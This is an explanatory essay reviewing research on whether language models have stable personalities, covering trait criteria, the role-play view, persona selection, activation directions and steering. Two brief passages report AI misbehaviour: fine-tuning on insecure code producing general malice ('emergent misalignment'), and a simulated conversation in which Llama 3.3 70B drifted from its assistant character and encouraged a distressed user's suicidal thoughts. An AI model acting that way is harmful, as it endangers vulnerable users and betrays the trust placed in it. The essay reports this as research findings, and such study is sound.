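*μ* is the overall average, and *τ* is how far the models together rate this word above or below it. *β* is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, *ι* is its distinctive response to this word, and *ε* is noise. Suppose the models rate "thunder" at 6 for excitement on average, and one model rates everything half a point higher than the others. We would expect it to rate "thunder" at 6.5. If it repeatedly gives 8, the extra 1.5 points are its distinctive response.

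Distinctive responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance, agreement among the models for 32.1%, and general tendencies and noise for about 51%. To check whether noise alone could produce the 16.9%, the researchers simulated data in which no model had distinctive responses. The estimated share from distinctive responses in that data was less than 0.033%.

The distinctive responses were also coherent. A model's responses on other qualities predicted them 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as another model's responses did. Kriegmair and Wulff call this pattern "machine individuality".

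With such a long list of words, though, some of the coherence could come from differences in vocabulary rather than character. If one model takes "bass" to mean a fish and the others take it to mean an instrument, its ratings of the word for sound, smell and taste will all be unusual every time. The researchers leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context.

The two studies still make it hard to argue that default models have no stable dispositions at all. It is much less clear how broad those dispositions are, or whether they should be called personality.

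### Six requirements for a personality

Zierahn and colleagues address that last question in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They take six characteristics of personality traits from psychology and ask whether models' answers to personality tests have them:

| Characteristic of traits | Evidence for it in models | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They are internal | Answers are consistent within and between some tests | Answers vary with the test format |
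| They are stable over time | Some repeated tests give similar scores | Another study found limited stability |
| They are consistent across situations | Very little | Scores change with prompts, personas and users |
| They differ between individuals | Some studies find different profiles | Most find one socially desirable profile |
| They influence behaviour | Assigned personalities change writing and risk-taking | Scores don't consistently predict bias, honesty or sycophancy |
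| They summarise behaviour | None cited | Models refuse some items, and others don't apply to them |

They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six. Fully meeting them is a demanding standard, because people's behaviour also varies a great deal with the situation, and their broad traits only weakly predict single acts.

The requirement that traits influence behaviour is the fairest of the six, because a trait that didn't affect what a model did would be useless. But the negative evidence here is about questionnaire scores, and a model can have a tendency that its scores don't predict.

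Psychologists require stability over time to distinguish a trait from a passing mood. This requirement is strange for a fixed version of a model, because its weights don't change. The nearest equivalent to a mood is the content of the current conversation, so the requirement largely reduces to consistency across situations.

Requiring consistency across situations is a fair test of a trait if the situations are ordinary. Zierahn and colleagues also count as inconsistency the many studies in which models changed their answers after being told to adopt a personality. But a friendly woman who plays a murderer on stage hasn't shown that her friendliness is unstable. Changes after a trivial rewording, or in response to an ordinary user, are much better evidence against a trait.

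A trait can describe a model without distinguishing it from other models. If every model hedged constantly, hedging would be useless for telling them apart but would still describe each one. In their later study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues traced only 3% of the variance in scores to differences between models. That is a serious problem for rankings, but it doesn't show that any given model lacks the tendencies they all share.

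The requirement that traits be internal is also reasonable. One objection that Zierahn and colleagues cite is that a model's answers may only reflect a probability distribution over words. This objection is weak, because every answer a language model gives comes from such a distribution, and the distribution comes from the model's weights, which are internal to the model. The more important question is whether one internal factor affects many kinds of behaviour, and questionnaires are a poor way to answer it.

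The last requirement concerns vocabulary. The item "I leave my belongings around" can't describe a chatbot. Müller and Sütterlin (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found five factors in models' behaviour that differ from the Big Five, and Contreras's factors, such as Deference and Verbosity, differ from them too. This is good evidence that human traits describe models badly, but it presupposes that there is something to describe.

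The verdict therefore supports two of the four claims, that questionnaires don't measure a model's personality and that human traits don't fit models. Zierahn and colleagues don't claim more than that. They allow that models may have other stable characteristics, and suggest that one might be how strictly a model follows instructions.

### The role-play view

On one view, a model could behave consistently and still have no character of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts with a simple way of turning a base model into a chatbot. A developer puts hidden text before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model predicts how the text would continue, and the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would say. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the hidden text, and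 a user can lead the chatbot to play a different role.

Shanahan and colleagues add that even comparing a model to an actor with one part is too definite. They use the example of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They argue that a model similarly maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one, and that each new sentence narrows the range. They write that "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

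The argument concerns base models, as the last two words of that quotation indicate. The paper calls the effect of fine-tuning on the role-play view "unclear" and says that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. People who cite the paper to show that today's chatbots have no character are applying its argument to systems it deliberately excluded.

Researchers could run the same test on personality by generating a model's self-description many times from the same starting point. If the model hasn't settled on a character, it should describe itself as shy in some runs and outgoing in others. Han and colleagues found that Big Five scores varied 40% less from run to run in post-trained models than in base models. Post-training may have narrowed the range of characters, or it may have taught the models a few standard answers.

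### The trained assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept much of the role-play view. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

Part of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the general malice that training on insecure code often causes. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the code is essentially the same but the wider malice doesn't appear. On their account, slipping flaws into someone's program suggests a malicious character, whereas supplying them on request suggests an obedient one. The result fits a trained character well, but the second model may simply have learned to write bad code when asked, while nothing in its training pushed it to change in other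 ways.

The authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude and tries to give it a character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that the company intends, and say that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Such a document shows what a developer wants, but Anthropic warned when it published the constitution that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. In an earlier article on persona vectors, which are patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, Anthropic called its efforts to shape those traits "more of an art than a science".

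Evidence from models' internal activations is more useful here than a statement of intentions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and tricksters, to roles such as analyst and reviewer.

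The researchers then located the default assistant among these roles. They scaled each direction from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles. The assistant was 0.03 from one end of the main direction, and at least 0.27 from either end of the other directions they checked. The default assistant therefore has a definite place among the characters a model can play. Its closest traits varied between models, and included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama.

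This direction may partly separate pretending from not pretending. The default answers came from prompts that assigned no role, and some of the role averages came from replies in which the model still called itself an AI. A direction that tracked how fully the model was acting would also have the default at one end. But steering away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities, which suggests that the direction affects which character appears.

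The models stayed in the default position during coding and how-to questions, but emotionally vulnerable users and demands that the models reflect on their own workings often moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

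So one character appears unprompted, which counts against the claim that all characters are equally available. It also gives way more easily than a person's character usually does. Whether to call it the model's own is partly a choice of words. Shanahan and colleagues themselves note that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does looks "a little moot" once a chatbot's role-play has real effects. How often the assistant character gives way, and to what, matters more for predicting a chatbot's behaviour.

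### Whether a model can become "more neurotic"

Suppose a model's neuroticism score rises from 2.0 to 3.1 after a change of prompt. A researcher who says the model has no intrinsic personality then reports that it has become "more neurotic". Whether the two claims are consistent depends on what "no intrinsic personality" means.

If "no intrinsic personality" means that questionnaires don't measure neuroticism in models, it contradicts a report that a model became more neurotic. The difference between two scores can't show a change in something neither score measures, so the researcher can say only that the answers to the neuroticism items changed. If the disclaimer means that none of the model's characters is its own, the researcher can consistently say that the character it is playing has become more neurotic, though this needs evidence beyond the questionnaire. If it means that human traits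 don't describe models, "neurotic" is the wrong word, and a narrower description such as "mentions more worries" would be better.

Fedorinina and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining "personality" as a pattern of questionnaire responses. But a reader may easily miss this definition because the paper's title asks whether your chatbot is an aggressive narcissist with depression.

A reported change can therefore be a change in answers, in expressed style or in disposition. A claim that the answers changed needs the least evidence. Balanced items, several wordings and a comparison with harmless prompt revisions are enough to show that the prompt changed how the model fills in the questionnaire.

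A change in expressed style means that the model's ordinary writing gives a different impression. To show this, researchers need people to rate the writing without knowing which prompt produced it. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, used another model as the judge instead. They had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 conversations in English and as many in Japanese, varying its assigned trait, role and style. When they assigned no trait or style, the judge rated GPT-5.2 in English as more conscientious and less open when it played a salesperson than when it played a chat partner.

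The role explained about 42% of the variation in expressed openness, compared with 25% for an explicit instruction to be open. For neuroticism, the trait instruction explained 93%. Nagao and colleagues say they measured perceived expression, not "true" personality, and they had no human raters to confirm it. Their results show that a model may give a different impression just because it has a different job. A model that sells televisions can sound different from one that chats even if their tendencies are the same.

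A change in disposition has to appear in what the model does, across situations that the researchers didn't use to produce the change. Even a change in choices can mislead. In one scenario from Liu and colleagues, there are bags of groceries around a kitchen, and Llama 3.1 8B normally chooses the organised option. When steered with an axis built from reasoning, it left the bags alone because that felt "more spontaneous and flexible". When steered with an axis built from final answers, it made the same choice but wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack, which Liu and colleagues call trait drift. Counting choices would record the same fall in organisation both times, although the model steered with the second axis might also neglect things that a spontaneous person would do gladly.

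Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, come closer to the evidence needed to show a change in disposition. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. They then looked for features inside an 8B model that were active for one reaction and not the other. Their conscientiousness feature was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. After they reworded everything, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't depend on particular words. Rewording affected the neuroticism feature more, reducing the difference between its two counts from 274 to 151.

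Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's advice in both directions on a separate set of scenarios. It also changed the model's performance on tests of social ability that don't measure personality. Zhang and colleagues consider these gains and losses similar to those in people. Their selection rule was lenient, since a feature qualified if changing it clearly affected the answer to even one trial question. They also studied only one small model and changed its activations directly, so they haven't shown that a persona prompt or a long conversation produces the same kind of change.
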